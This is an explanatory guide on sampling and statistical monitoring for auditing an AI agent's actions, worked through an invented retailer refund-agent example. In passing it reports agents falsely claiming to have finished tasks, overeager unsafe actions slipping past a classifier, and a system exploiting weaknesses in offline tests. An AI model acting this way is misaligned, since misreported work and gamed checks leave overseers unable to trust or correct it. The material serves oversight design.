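For cleared credits, the retailer would do better to reduce false alarms than to correct for them afterwards. A second reviewer could check each apparent error before the retailer counts it. In a sample of 200, this would usually add only two or three reviews. The retailer would still need to allow for errors the first reviewer missed.

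### Errors with a common cause

Errors often come in clusters, because one faulty prompt or tool can cause errors in many actions. Suppose, in the invented example, that the tool for looking up orders sometimes returns the wrong data for an hour or so. Credits issued in the same hour then tend to be right or wrong together. To save time, staff choose 20 hours at random and review 10 cleared credits from each. The 200 reviewed credits cover only 20 hours, and after the first few credits from an hour, the rest add little information.

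The *design effect* measures this loss. If staff review m credits from each cluster, it is:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, is the share of variation that is between clusters. It is 0 if credits from the same hour are no more alike than any others, and 1 if the credits within each hour are either all correct or all wrong. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent reviews that would be equally informative.

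If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 200 reviews provide about as much information as 71 independent ones. A sample with no errors is then consistent with an error rate of up to about 4.2%, rather than 1.5%. The loss is larger when staff review many similar cases together. If ρ is 0.5, reviewing 12 credits permitted with a warning for a customer who keeps reporting missing parcels provides about as much information as reviewing two unrelated credits.

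Studies have found large design effects. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers from language models to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the 2,400 answers were only as informative as 407 independent ones. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, so it was about 2.4 times as wide as it would have been for 2,400 independent answers. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), intervals that allowed for clustering were a median of 4.1 times as wide as ordinary Wilson intervals.

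Staff can avoid most of this loss by drawing individual credits at random from the full list. The sample then gives a fair estimate of this month's errors, with the usual margin of error, however much those errors cluster. Clustering still matters if the retailer uses the result to predict next month's errors, because most of this month's might have come from a single tool failure that may not happen again.

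The retailer also has to estimate ρ from past reviews or incidents, because a clean sample provides no information about it. Bowyer and colleagues found that, in small samples, intervals with a standard adjustment for clusters still contained the true value less often than they should.

### Can sampling guard against rare disasters?

An error that occurs once in a million actions might do more damage than all the others combined, and a sample would almost certainly miss it. This is a good objection to relying on sampling alone. To have a 95% chance of including at least one such error, an organisation would need to review 2,995,731 actions. In the invented example, these reviews would cost about $15 million and take the staff more than 400 years. The agent would need about five years to issue that many credits, and on average about three of them would be disasters. Even if staff reviewed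 every credit, they would discover each disaster only after it had happened.

The organisation can't ignore such errors just because they are rare. If each one cost the retailer $10 million, the average loss would be $10 per credit, which is more than the $8 per warned credit that ordinary errors cost without reviews.

A larger set of tests doesn't solve the problem either. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should shift the odds that a system has a given rate of harm rather than half that rate. After 520 clean tests, the odds of a 1% rate compared with a 0.5% rate fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds of a 0.1% rate compared with a 0.05% rate fall by only about a quarter. Even 100,000 clean tests cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, which is 14 times the rate of a one-in-a-million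 error. The calculation assumes that the tests are roughly independent, and clustered tests would provide even less evidence.

Kaur recommends tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply. If a test provokes a failure in 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones, one clean run provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean results from a test looking for a harm rate of 0.1%. These figures are illustrative, and such a test may be hard to design. The retailer could try one on a copy of its system, for instance by sending the agent messages designed to make it credit every customer at once. This could reveal a weakness before the agent goes live, but it would not stop the action afterwards.

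An action therefore needs a hard control if a single error would be intolerable and irreversible. If there are few such actions, the organisation should hold each one for a person's approval. For the retailer, these might include deleting backups, sending customer data outside the company or issuing credits to thousands of accounts at once. If there are too many for people to approve, an automated check must examine each one before it runs and block those that fail.

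Automated checks miss some errors as well. Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of the overeager actions in its test. If a check missed the same share of disasters that occur once in a million actions, about one action in six million would still cause a disaster, and disasters might be harder to recognise than Anthropic's test cases. The retailer should also cap the total value of credits that the agent can issue in an hour, to limit the damage if both the check and a person miss an error.

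The automated check also produces useful evidence when it blocks an action. At a miss rate of 17%, it would block about five dangerous actions for every one it let through, so the retailer would probably see a blocked attempt before a disaster. Staff should examine every blocked attempt, because there will be too few to sample.

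## How to divide reviews between warned and unwarned actions

In the invented refund example, the agent issues 2,000 warned and 47,500 cleared credits a month, and staff can review 600. If all 600 reviews go to warned credits, those credits contain 60 errors on average and staff recognise 48 of them, more than under any other division of the reviews. But staff learn nothing about the cleared credits, which contain 190 errors, almost half the total. If the retailer mainly wants to know how many errors the agent makes, most of the reviews should go to cleared credits, even though staff will rarely find errors there.

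### Reviewing to correct errors

A review pays for itself if the loss it can be expected to avert is greater than its cost:

p × s × L(1 − r) > c

Here s is the share of errors that reviewers recognise. As before, p is the probability of an error, L the loss it causes, r the share of that loss left after reversal and c the cost of a review. In the invented example, where L(1 − r) is $72, reviewing a warned credit averts an average loss of $5.76 and costs $5, so the review is just worthwhile. Reviewing a cleared credit averts an average loss of only $0.23 (0.004 × 0.8 × $72).

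The break-even error rate is about 8.7%, so close to 10% that the retailer should apply the test to each rule separately. Suppose half of the warnings come from a rule whose warned credits are wrong 15% of the time, and half from a rule whose warned credits are wrong 5% of the time. Reviews then avert $8.64 under the first rule and $2.88 under the second, so the retailer should concentrate on the first. A cleared credit with an average error rate would be worth reviewing only if an error cost more than about $1,700, and the retailer already holds credits that large.

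If more actions pass the test than staff can review, staff should start with the reviews that avert the most loss per hour. An hour-long review that averts $20 is worth less than four 15-minute reviews that avert $8 each.

The rule has two weaknesses. It counts only the error under review, although finding one wrong credit can lead staff to a faulty tool that has caused a hundred more. It also requires an estimate of p, and if the retailer reviews only the actions it already considers risky, it will never discover that its estimates for the rest were wrong.

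### Reviewing to estimate the total

To estimate the number of errors, the retailer can draw a random sample from each stratum, multiply each sample's error rate by the size of its stratum, and add the results. This is *stratified sampling*. The *standard error* measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth. For two strata it is:

Standard error = √(N₁²S₁²/n₁ + N₂²S₂²/n₂)

N is the number of actions in a stratum and n is the number reviewed. S is the standard deviation, which for a yes-or-no outcome is √(p(1 − p)). The formula omits the finite population correction, which makes little difference here. The calculations below assume that reviewers recognise every error.

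One extra review in a stratum reduces N²S²/n by about N²S²/n². If the reduction is larger in one stratum than in the other, moving a review there makes the estimate more precise. The best division therefore makes NS/n equal in both strata, so n should be proportional to N × S. This is called *Neyman allocation*. *TS-Neyman* (2026) applies it to a similar problem, in which a tester has a large pool of inputs for an AI model but can get expert labels for only some of them.

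| Stratum (invented figures) | N | S | N × S | Share of 600 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 2,000 | 0.300 | 600 | 100 |
| Cleared | 47,500 | 0.063 | 2,998 | 500 |

Each cleared credit is much more predictable than a warned one, but there are 24 times as many cleared credits, so they contribute most of the uncertainty about the total.

The retailer doesn't know the error rates in advance, but a rough guess is good enough. If it guessed that 0.1% of cleared credits were wrong, instead of the true 0.4%, it would review 171 warned and 429 cleared credits. The standard error would be 152 errors, compared with 147 under the ideal division.

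Taking the rate straight from a small first sample is riskier. If a sample of cleared credits contained no errors, the estimated S would be zero, and the formula would assign them no further reviews. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work by Cai and Rafi showing that noise from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than a balanced division. The retailer can avoid a zero estimate by never assuming a rate below a fixed minimum, such as 0.1%.

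### Comparing the divisions

The table compares four ways to use 600 reviews in the invented example. The net value is the loss averted, assuming 80% recognition, minus the $3,000 cost of the reviews.

| Warned / cleared reviews | Errors examined, on average | Net value | Standard error of estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 / 0 | 60 | +$456 | No estimate possible |
| 400 / 200 | 41 | −$650 | 214 |
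| 100 / 500 (Neyman) | 12 | −$2,309 | 147 |
| 24 / 576 (proportional to size) | 5 | −$2,729 | 175 |

None of these allocations gives a precise monthly estimate. The true total is 390 errors, and even under Neyman allocation the 95% margin of error is about 290. With the 400 and 200 split it is about 420, which is more than the total. If the error rates are stable, the retailer can average the estimates over a year, which reduces the standard error of the monthly average to about 62 under the split and 42 under Neyman allocation.

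The 200 reviews of cleared credits cost $1,000 a month and avert about $46 of losses, so the retailer pays roughly $950 a month for a reasonable chance of noticing a serious problem. If the error rate among cleared credits were 2%, or 950 errors a month, the sample would include at least two errors in about 91% of months. At the true rate of 0.4%, this would happen in about 19% of months.

The best compromise depends on how much the retailer values this knowledge, so no formula determines it. The 400 and 200 split is sensible if the retailer mainly wants to correct errors but needs some protection in case the check fails. If the retailer has promised a regulator or a board an accurate error count, it should move closer to Neyman allocation.

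### Weighting each error by its chance of selection

Suppose staff in the invented example review 400 warned credits and find 40 errors, then review 200 cleared credits and find one. The combined error rate is 41 in 600, or 6.8%. Applying this rate to all 49,500 permitted credits would give an estimate of about 3,400 errors, which is far too high because staff reviewed a much larger share of the warned credits than of the cleared ones.

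The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, corrects for this by dividing each error found by its inclusion probability:

Estimated total = sum of 1/π over the errors found

Here π is the inclusion probability. A warned credit had a 400 in 2,000 chance of selection, or 0.2, so each error found represents 5 errors. A cleared credit had a 200 in 47,500 chance, so each error found represents 237.5. The estimate is 40 × 5 + 1 × 237.5 = 437.5 errors. If reviewers recognise only 80% of errors, the retailer should also divide the result by 0.8.

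Finding one more error among the warned credits would raise the estimate from 437.5 to 442.5. Finding one more among the cleared credits would raise it to 675, and finding none there would lower it to 200. In this example, a sample of 200 cleared credits contains no errors in 45% of months, one in 36%, two in 14% and three or more in 5%. The estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that its results average out to the correct total over many samples, but a single month's estimate can be badly wrong. A jump from 200 to 675 may be due to two chance findings.

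With these weights, the retailer can also change its sampling rates partway through a month. If the rate for warned credits falls from 20% to 10% on the 15th, each error counts as 5 before that date and 10 afterwards. Credits that the retailer always reviews under a fixed rule, such as those to an account with an earlier reversal, have an inclusion probability of 1, so each error in them counts once. If a reviewer picks a credit on a hunch, staff should correct any error they find but include the credit in the estimate only if the random draw also selected it.

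### Why every permitted action needs some chance of review

Suppose the retailer exempts credits under $10 from review because errors in them cost little. A fault could then make half of those credits wrong without changing the estimate. Errors in any group with an inclusion probability of zero have no effect on the estimate, so the retailer would have to describe it as covering only credits of $10 or more.

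The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faces this problem on a large scale. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg et al., 2022) describes its two kinds of audit. Operational audits target returns that are likely to understate the tax owed. A separate programme audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate the total shortfall, which one official estimate put at $441 billion. The IRS doesn't use the targeted audits to estimate misreported individual income. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers, and there has been pressure to reduce them.

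Henderson and colleagues, several of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could both bring in money and estimate the total tax shortfall. They used data from the random audits of 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for the whole population. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted shortfall brought in a lot of money, but a model trained on those returns gave a substantially biased estimate of the total. Adding even a small number of random audits greatly reduced the bias but did not guarantee an unbiased estimate.

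Their own method groups returns by predicted risk, gives riskier groups a higher chance of selection, and then selects at random within each group. Because the chances are known, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator can correct for the differences between them. The method recovered about as much money as the alternatives, but its estimates varied more. To limit that variation, the method includes an optional minimum probability for each group.

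A review probability barely above zero makes the estimate right on average but too variable to be useful. If the retailer reviewed one in 10,000 small credits, it would find no errors in most months, and then a single error would add 10,000 to the estimate.

### Sampling by risk score with a minimum rate

The retailer can apply the same approach to its cleared credits. Suppose a model gives each credit a risk score, and the 4,750 with the highest scores contain half of the 190 errors. Their error rate is then 2%, compared with about 0.2% for the others. The table shows ways to divide the 200 reviews of cleared credits. Its figures and those above are invented.

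| High-score / other reviews | Errors examined, on average | Weight of an error in the other group | Standard error for cleared credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 180 (same rate for all) | 0.8 | 237.5 | 212 |
| 50 / 150 (Neyman) | 1.3 | 285 | 189 |
| 110 / 90 (half at random, half by score) | 2.4 | 475 | 221 |
| 180 / 20 | 3.6 | 2,138 | 453 |

In the third row, the retailer draws 100 credits at random from all the cleared ones and another 100 from the high-score group. Staff examine three times as many errors as they would by sampling at a single rate, and the estimate is almost as precise. The random half also sets a minimum sampling rate, so no error can count for more than twice as much as under uniform sampling. If the score did not predict errors, the standard error would rise to about 286, compared with about 600 under the division in the last row.

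Risk scores for agents can be at least this informative. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a small detector that needs little compute and looks for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but has not. When it flagged the riskiest 10% of runs in a benchmark, it caught 72% of these cases, and half of the flagged runs were false alarms. But the retailer's cleared credits have already passed one check, so the remaining errors may be harder for a score to detect.

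Pinterest uses a score in this way every day, though to check content rather than agents. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to posts violating its rules. A post's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The constant keeps every post's chance above zero, and a new post without a score gets a substitute, such as the day's median. A language model, not the score, determines whether each selected post violates the rules, and people check some of its verdicts. The company selects posts for these checks using the same random design, because the model's error rate may differ for risky or popular posts.

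Pinterest reports that its system cut operating costs more than tenfold and labelling time about fifteenfold. These savings came from replacing human reviewers with a language model, so they don't show how much the sampling method saved. Pinterest also keeps its violation rates confidential, which makes its results difficult to check. YouTube adopted a similar method because uniform samples usually contained too few violations, according to *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2019).

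### How much a model can save

Most recent tests of such methods use AI benchmarks or survey data with known answers, so researchers can compare each estimate with the truth. Liu, Liu and colleagues had a smaller model answer each question ten times and grouped the questions by how much its answers disagreed (*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, 2026). They sampled more heavily from the groups with more disagreement to estimate how well a larger model performed. On average, the method needed 22.9% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same precision.

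The method may succeed partly because it keeps sampling rates similar across groups. The formula adds a constant of 0.75 to an estimated standard deviation that cannot exceed 0.5, so no group's sampling rate can be more than about 1.7 times another's. When the researchers instead gave each question its own probability and weight, the results were worse than with uniform sampling. The smaller model was sometimes confident about questions that were difficult for the larger one, so those questions were unlikely to be selected but had very large weights when they were. The study also assumes that each question has a correct answer and a reliable label, which is often not true of refunds.

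Larger differences in sampling rates can reduce error further or increase it. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested allocating reviews by score on 19 question-answering systems, using human judgements of whether each answer's cited evidence supported it. Compared with sampling each score group in proportion to its size, the method helped for 13 of the 19 systems. It reduced the squared error by up to 49.5% for one system and increased it by up to 71.7% for another. In one system where it failed, the automatic scores rated the answers in the top group as almost certainly good, so the method cut the number of reviews there from 25 to five. People judged 23% of the answers in that group to be unsupported. An organisation risks the same mistake if it stops reviewing cleared actions because its check cleared them with high confidence.

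The study also tested pilots, in which the first labels determine where to collect the rest. Allocations based only on the pilot did worse than allocations based only on the scores for all 19 systems. Averaging the two allocations did better than using the scores alone for 17 systems, but the usual 95% confidence intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. The researchers recommend starting with a simpler method that groups the items by score, samples each group in proportion to its size and takes a weighted average of the human verdicts.

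This is good advice for dividing reviews within the cleared credits, where the retailer knows little about its score. It would be too cautious for dividing reviews between warned and cleared credits, because proportional division covered only 24 warned credits in the earlier comparison and had a larger standard error than Neyman allocation. The items in the study were also not rare errors, so its percentages may not apply to refunds.

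A model can also help after the reviews by predicting the outcome for every action. Reviewers can then use the reviewed sample to correct the total of its predictions. However, once Liu, Zou and colleagues had divided the items into ten score groups, even the best fixed correction reduced the squared error by only 1% to 5%, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the scores.

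*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) proposes mixing score-based and uniform sampling to limit the damage from a bad score. The method uses early labels to choose the mixture and moves towards uniform sampling if the score looks unreliable. In tests on survey, census and text data, it was essentially never worse than either approach alone. Its mathematical guarantee holds only for large samples and requires a good estimate of the model's errors, and its results are sensitive to a setting that the user must choose. The retailer finds only one or two errors a month among its reviewed cleared credits, which is too little data to tune such a method, so a fixed half-and-half mixture is easier to defend.

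Two other proposals show that this work is unfinished. In *Active Measurement* (Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, 2025), the model is updated with each batch of human labels and helps choose the next batch, while the estimated total remains unbiased. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives the best probabilities for selecting inputs but leaves testing them to future work.

### Audits triggered by rules

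Reviewing only warned actions means relying on rules to decide what deserves attention. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, measured what such rules can miss. In their system, rules that take little compute select some of an agent's proposed actions, and a language model examines those before they run. They compared this with having the model examine every action, using 149 recorded runs from a benchmark of workplace tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

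| | Every action audited | Only actions selected by rules |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs detected | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs wrongly flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Audits per run | 8.15 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |

Tokens are the units of text that a language model processes, and they largely determine the cost of running it. The rules reduced token use by 69% and halved the false alarms, but the system detected 59 unsafe runs instead of 66.

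The detection rates may be too high for both approaches. The auditing model's provider sometimes refused to process a request, usually because the run contained something harmful, and the researchers counted each refusal as a detection. Without the refusals, the rates could be as low as 64.2% for full auditing and 55.6% for the rules. The fall in false alarms may also be unreliable. It amounts to four fewer safe runs flagged out of 68, and on a separate validation set, tuning the rules and the auditing instructions doubled the false alarm rate from 12.1% to 24.2%. Tuning was still essential, because the untuned rules detected only 37% of unsafe runs in the main test.

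Full auditing caught ten unsafe runs that the rule-based system missed. In five of them, the trigger rules didn't cover the action that revealed the problem, so the model never examined it. The researchers knew about these misses because they had also audited everything. A company that used only the rules would have no record of them and might conclude that its rules worked well.

Also auditing a random sample of the other actions would help fill this gap. The rules skipped about 5.8 actions per run, so auditing a random 5% of those would add only about 0.3 audits per run to the existing 2.33. The sample would usually miss any particular unsafe action, but over thousands of runs it would show how often the rules miss unsafe actions.

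### Keeping the selection unpredictable

A random sample is representative only if nobody can predict which actions it will include. If the retailer reviewed every fifth warned credit, or only those issued on Mondays, a dishonest customer could learn the pattern and avoid it.

The retailer should therefore make a separate random draw for each credit and hide the result from the agent. It can publish the sampling rates, since knowing that a fifth of warned credits are reviewed doesn't reveal which ones. Reviewers should not be able to replace a difficult case with an easier one, because the sample would no longer be random.

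Bodkin and colleagues include similar safeguards in their proposal to test whether AI researchers understand their own work. Auditors would choose part of the work at random and prepare the audit without telling the people responsible. They would then notify those people too late for them to fill gaps in their understanding before the meeting. The auditors could drop a case they had chosen themselves if it looked low-risk, but they would have to carry out every audit that the random draw required.

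A low sampling rate is not a strong deterrent, even when reviews are unpredictable. Suppose, in the invented example, that a customer discovers how to word a complaint so that it never triggers a warning. If staff review only warned credits, they will never examine this customer's claims. If they review 200 cleared credits a month at random, they have about a 0.4% chance of examining any one claim and about a 34% chance of examining at least one of 100 false claims. One person could easily escape notice for months, but if the trick spread and customers made 1,000 such claims, staff would almost certainly examine at least one.

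## When to raise or lower the sampling rate

The sampling rates in the refund example suit the error rates that the retailer expects. If staff find more errors, or go for months with hardly any, the retailer should reconsider the sampling rates. Factories have had written rules for when to change theirs since the 1940s. Agreeing on a rule in advance makes it harder for a manager to cut reviews just because staff are busy.

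### Dodge's plan for a production line

H. F. Dodge published his continuous sampling plan in 1943, for goods that come off a production line one at a time. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes the plan's steps. An inspector examines every item until a chosen number in a row, i, have no defects. The inspector then examines only a fraction, f, of the items. If one of those is defective, the inspector goes back to examining every item until another i in a row have no defects.

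Let p be the share of items that are defective. The chance that i items in a row are good is (1 − p)ⁱ, and a phase of full inspection lasts (1 − (1 − p)ⁱ) ÷ (p(1 − p)ⁱ) items on average. A sampling phase lasts 1 ÷ (fp) items, because each item has a probability fp of being both defective and examined. Dividing the items examined in both phases by all the items that pass gives:

Average share inspected, F = f ÷ [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ]

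If the inspector replaces every defective item with a good one, the remaining defect rate is:

Defect rate left = p(1 − F)

With i = 50 and f = 1/20, a defect rate of 1% leads to about 65 items of full inspection followed by about 2,000 items of sampling. At 5%, full inspection lasts about 240 items and sampling about 400.

| Defect rate | Average share inspected | Defect rate left |
|---|---|---|
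| 0.4% | 6% | 0.38% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.92% |
| 5% | 41% | 2.97% |
| 10% | 91% | 0.89% |

The share of items still defective after inspection peaks at about 3.0%, when 4.9% are defective beforehand. The standards body ASTM (2021) calls this peak the *average outgoing quality limit*. When more than 4.9% are defective beforehand, the inspector examines so many items that fewer defects get through.

The retailer's staff could not follow this plan. In the invented example, 10% of warned credits are wrong, so the plan would require about 1,820 reviews of them a month, three times what staff can do, plus another 2,870 for the cleared credits. The 3% limit also depends on reviewers catching every error. If they catch only 80%, they return to sampling too soon, review 77% of warned credits and leave an error rate of 3.8%.

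### Switching rules in ISO 2859-1

The international standard ISO 2859-1 applies to batches. The inspector examines a sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains few enough defects. The benchmark is the *acceptance quality limit*, which ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) defines as the worst tolerable average over a continuing series of batches. Normal inspection applies while there is no reason to suspect that quality is unacceptable. Tightened inspection has a stricter criterion for accepting a batch, and reduced inspection has a smaller sample. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the moves between them:

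| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened | Normal | 5 consecutive batches pass |
| Normal | Reduced | A running score of good results reaches 30 |
| Reduced | Normal | 1 batch fails |
| Tightened | Stop sampling | 5 batches fail during tightened inspection |

If batches of acceptable quality pass 95% of the time, two or more out of five will fail about 2% of the time. If quality worsens until only half of the batches pass, two or more out of five will fail 81% of the time.

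Reduced inspection requires a run of good results and ends after a single failure. An organisation that reviews AI agents should copy this asymmetry, because reviewing too little for a month usually does more harm than reviewing too much. In the last row, if quality stays bad, the standard stops acceptance by sampling altogether instead of prescribing ever more sampling. The equivalent for an agent is to hold the action.

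ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current edition, adds a procedure for skipping randomly chosen batches when quality is consistently good. The standard covers one producer using one production process, so anyone with several producers or processes must apply it to each separately.

### Where agents differ from factories

The process that produces an agent's actions can change suddenly. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists shifts in prompts, users and retrieved documents, as well as model updates and hostile use. After any of these, a long run of good reviews may no longer reflect how the system behaves. Frequent changes also undermine Dodge's formulas, which give averages over long runs. Mayureesawan simulated production runs of 200 to 15,000 items and found the formulas very good approximations from 2,000 items upwards.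 The retailer issues 2,000 warned credits a month, so the formulas would be less reliable if it updated the agent every week.

Errors with a common cause also make the formulas wrong, but they do not always make the plan perform worse. Suppose, in the invented example, that the order-lookup tool fails for one hour in ten, that half of the cleared credits issued during that hour are wrong, and that all other cleared credits are right. The average error rate is 5%, for which the formulas give 41% of credits inspected and 3.0% left wrong. But with about 66 cleared credits an hour, the plan would inspect roughly 16% and leave about 2.3% wrong, because it would switch to full inspection during most failures and back again soon after.

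That works only if the inspector learns of the first error immediately. The retailer gives a missing parcel up to a week to turn up, so staff would begin full inspection a week after the failure had ended. When a review reveals an error, they should instead use the stored records to examine other credits issued around the same time, most of which they can still cancel for another week.

### Resets, separate rates and a floor

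The retailer should treat each new model, prompt, tool or policy version as a new process and return to a higher starting rate. Staff complete about 100 reviews in five days, and about 33 of these are normally of cleared credits. Suppose they raise the 33 to 80 for credits issued in the first five days after an update. If the update has pushed the error rate among cleared credits from 0.4% to 5%, they have a 96% chance of recognising at least one error, compared with 74% at the usual rate. If nothing has changed, they still have a 23% chance of recognising at least one, so a single error is a reason to look further but doesn't prove that the update failed.

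*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method with a similar opening phase, in which the audit rate stays fixed for a set number of cases before the results can influence it. If an outside company supplies the model and can change it without notice, the retailer could also reset on a schedule, such as once a quarter.

Each type of action needs its own sampling rate and its own record of results. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild decline in quality in only one group of an AI system's answers. A monitor that tracked each group separately detected the decline when sampling 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers, but one that pooled all the groups never did at any of those rates.

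The rate also needs a floor, for the same reason that cleared actions need one. In Li's tests, the cheapest configuration let the rate fall to 2% when nothing seemed wrong, and it missed most declines. A percentage alone is not enough for rare actions. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) notes that a low audit rate suffices only if there is enough volume to produce results. An action type with 50 warnings a month would get five reviews at a 10% rate, so the retailer could set the floor at 10% or 20 reviews a month, whichever is higher.

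### Why daily checks cause false alarms

A manager who sees the results every day will be tempted to react as soon as they look significant. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if someone runs it once, on a date fixed in advance. Thirty independent tests would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Daily checks of a growing sample reuse earlier data, so the chance keeps rising with more checks, but more slowly than it would with independent tests.

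Li measured the effect with an ordinary test on a rolling window of results, repeated after every new observation. The test raised false alarms in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another, although nothing in them had changed. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, found a similar problem with confidence intervals. They simulated 200 streams of results and recalculated a 95% interval after each episode, up to 3,000 per stream. The interval contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of the streams.

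Staff could avoid this by looking only once a month, but then a serious fault might run for weeks.

### A test that staff can check at any time

A *sequential test* allows continual checking, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) explains. The test uses a score that starts at 1 and compares how well two hypotheses predict the results. If the "no change" hypothesis is true, the probability that the score ever reaches 1 ÷ α is at most α, however often the results are checked. A threshold of 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

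In the invented example, 10% of warned credits are wrong and reviewers recognise 80% of errors, so they normally report errors in 8% of reviews. The retailer wants to know if that rate doubles to 16%. Each reported error multiplies the score by 0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2, and each credit that passes review multiplies it by 0.84 ÷ 0.92, or about 0.913.

| Reviews so far (invented) | Errors reported | Calculation | Score |
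|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2² × 0.913¹⁸ | 0.8 |
| 40 | 6 | 2⁶ × 0.913³⁴ | 2.9 |
| 60 | 11 | 2¹¹ × 0.913⁴⁹ | 23.7 |

By the 60th review the score has passed 20, so staff investigate. If the reported rate really has doubled, the test needs about 95 reviews on average, which takes a week at a 20% sampling rate. If the reported rate has jumped to 40%, about 15 reviews are enough.

Staff should enter results in the order the system selected the credits, because easy cases close first and difficult ones may contain more errors. They should also count a group of linked warnings once, since the test assumes that one result does not make the next more likely.

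A *confidence sequence* is the equivalent for estimates. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines it as a series of ranges over time that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true value. An ordinary interval offers this guarantee only for a sample size fixed in advance. In the simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the confidence sequence contained the true value at every point in 99.5% of streams. It was wider than the ordinary interval at the end because it must remain valid whenever the results are checked. Their guarantee requires a minimum audit rate and does not cover clustered tasks or an agent that changes partway through.

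The score can also set the sampling rate. In Li's version, the rate rises proportionally from the floor towards 100% as the score approaches its threshold. With a floor of 10% and a score halfway to the threshold, the rate would be 55%. The retailer's staff could not review that many credits, so the upper end would have to be about 25%. The rate depends only on earlier results, so each credit's inclusion probability is still known. In Li's tests, this method saved money but was slower to detect declines, and for slight declines it did no better than a fixed rate with the same budget. A simple rule with two or three rates is probably good enough for most organisations.

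### When the reviewer has changed

Reported errors can rise because the reviewer has changed, even if the agent has not become worse. A new reviewer may be stricter, or the supplier of a reviewing model may have updated it. Li's solution is to have the reviewing model regularly re-score a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. The agent cannot affect these items, so any change in their scores must come from the reviewer.

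With 200 old cases and one re-scored for every five new ones, the method detected a real model update in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 old cases and one re-scored for every 20 new ones, it wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated changes in the reviewer to the product. An organisation that uses a model as a reviewer should therefore re-score old cases often enough to notice a change before the main alarm goes off. For human reviewers, who might remember old cases, planted errors serve a similar purpose.

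### Good results just before a change

Any rule that lowers the sampling rate after good results may leave it at its lowest when conditions change. A reset helps only with changes that someone knows about. For other changes, the retailer can work out how long a problem would go undetected at each rate. The table assumes that the true error rate among warned credits doubles from 10% to 20%, and that the sequential test restarts when this happens.

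| Sampling rate (invented) | Days to select 95 credits | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | 48 |
| 10% | 14 | 95 |
| 5% | 29 | 190 |
| 2% | 71 | 475 |

Reviews can take another week to finish. At a 20% sampling rate, the alarm would come just as the window for undoing the first of the extra errors closed. At 10%, it would come a week later. A floor of 10% is defensible if the retailer is mainly worried about sudden failures, which take far fewer reviews to detect, but a much lower rate would leave it exposed for a month or more.

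The sequential test can have the same problem. During a good month of 400 reviews, the score falls to about 0.00001, and after a change it would take more than 300 extra reviews to return to 1. The retailer should therefore restart the test every month. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year could be as high as 46%. Raising the threshold from 20 to 240 keeps the yearly chance at 5%, but detecting a doubling then takes about 165 reviews instead of 95.

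Signals that take less work to collect, such as daily counts of warnings or complaints, cover every credit and may reveal a change sooner, but they can't replace reviews. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* simulated a company that releases changes to an AI system based on offline tests, where the system eventually starts to exploit weaknesses in those tests. Auditing 40% of the outcomes detected the problem in 96% of runs, while a monitor that relied on the company's ordinary A/B tests, which compare versions with live users, detected it in 1.7%.

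### Turning a warning into a hold, a narrower rule or a clearance

If the reviews show that the rule itself is badly drawn, the rule should be changed rather than the sampling rate. The costs used earlier suggest when to change it. If delaying a correct credit costs $2, holding credits becomes cheaper than warning once about 11% of them are wrong. Reviewing a warned credit pays for itself only if at least 8.7% are wrong. Reviewers who recognise 80% of errors would report error rates of 8.8% and 6.9% at those two thresholds.

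| Change | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Hold the action | The lower end of the confidence interval is above the rate at which holding is cheaper, and staff can answer every request |
| Narrow the rule | Errors are concentrated in cases that the check can identify in advance |
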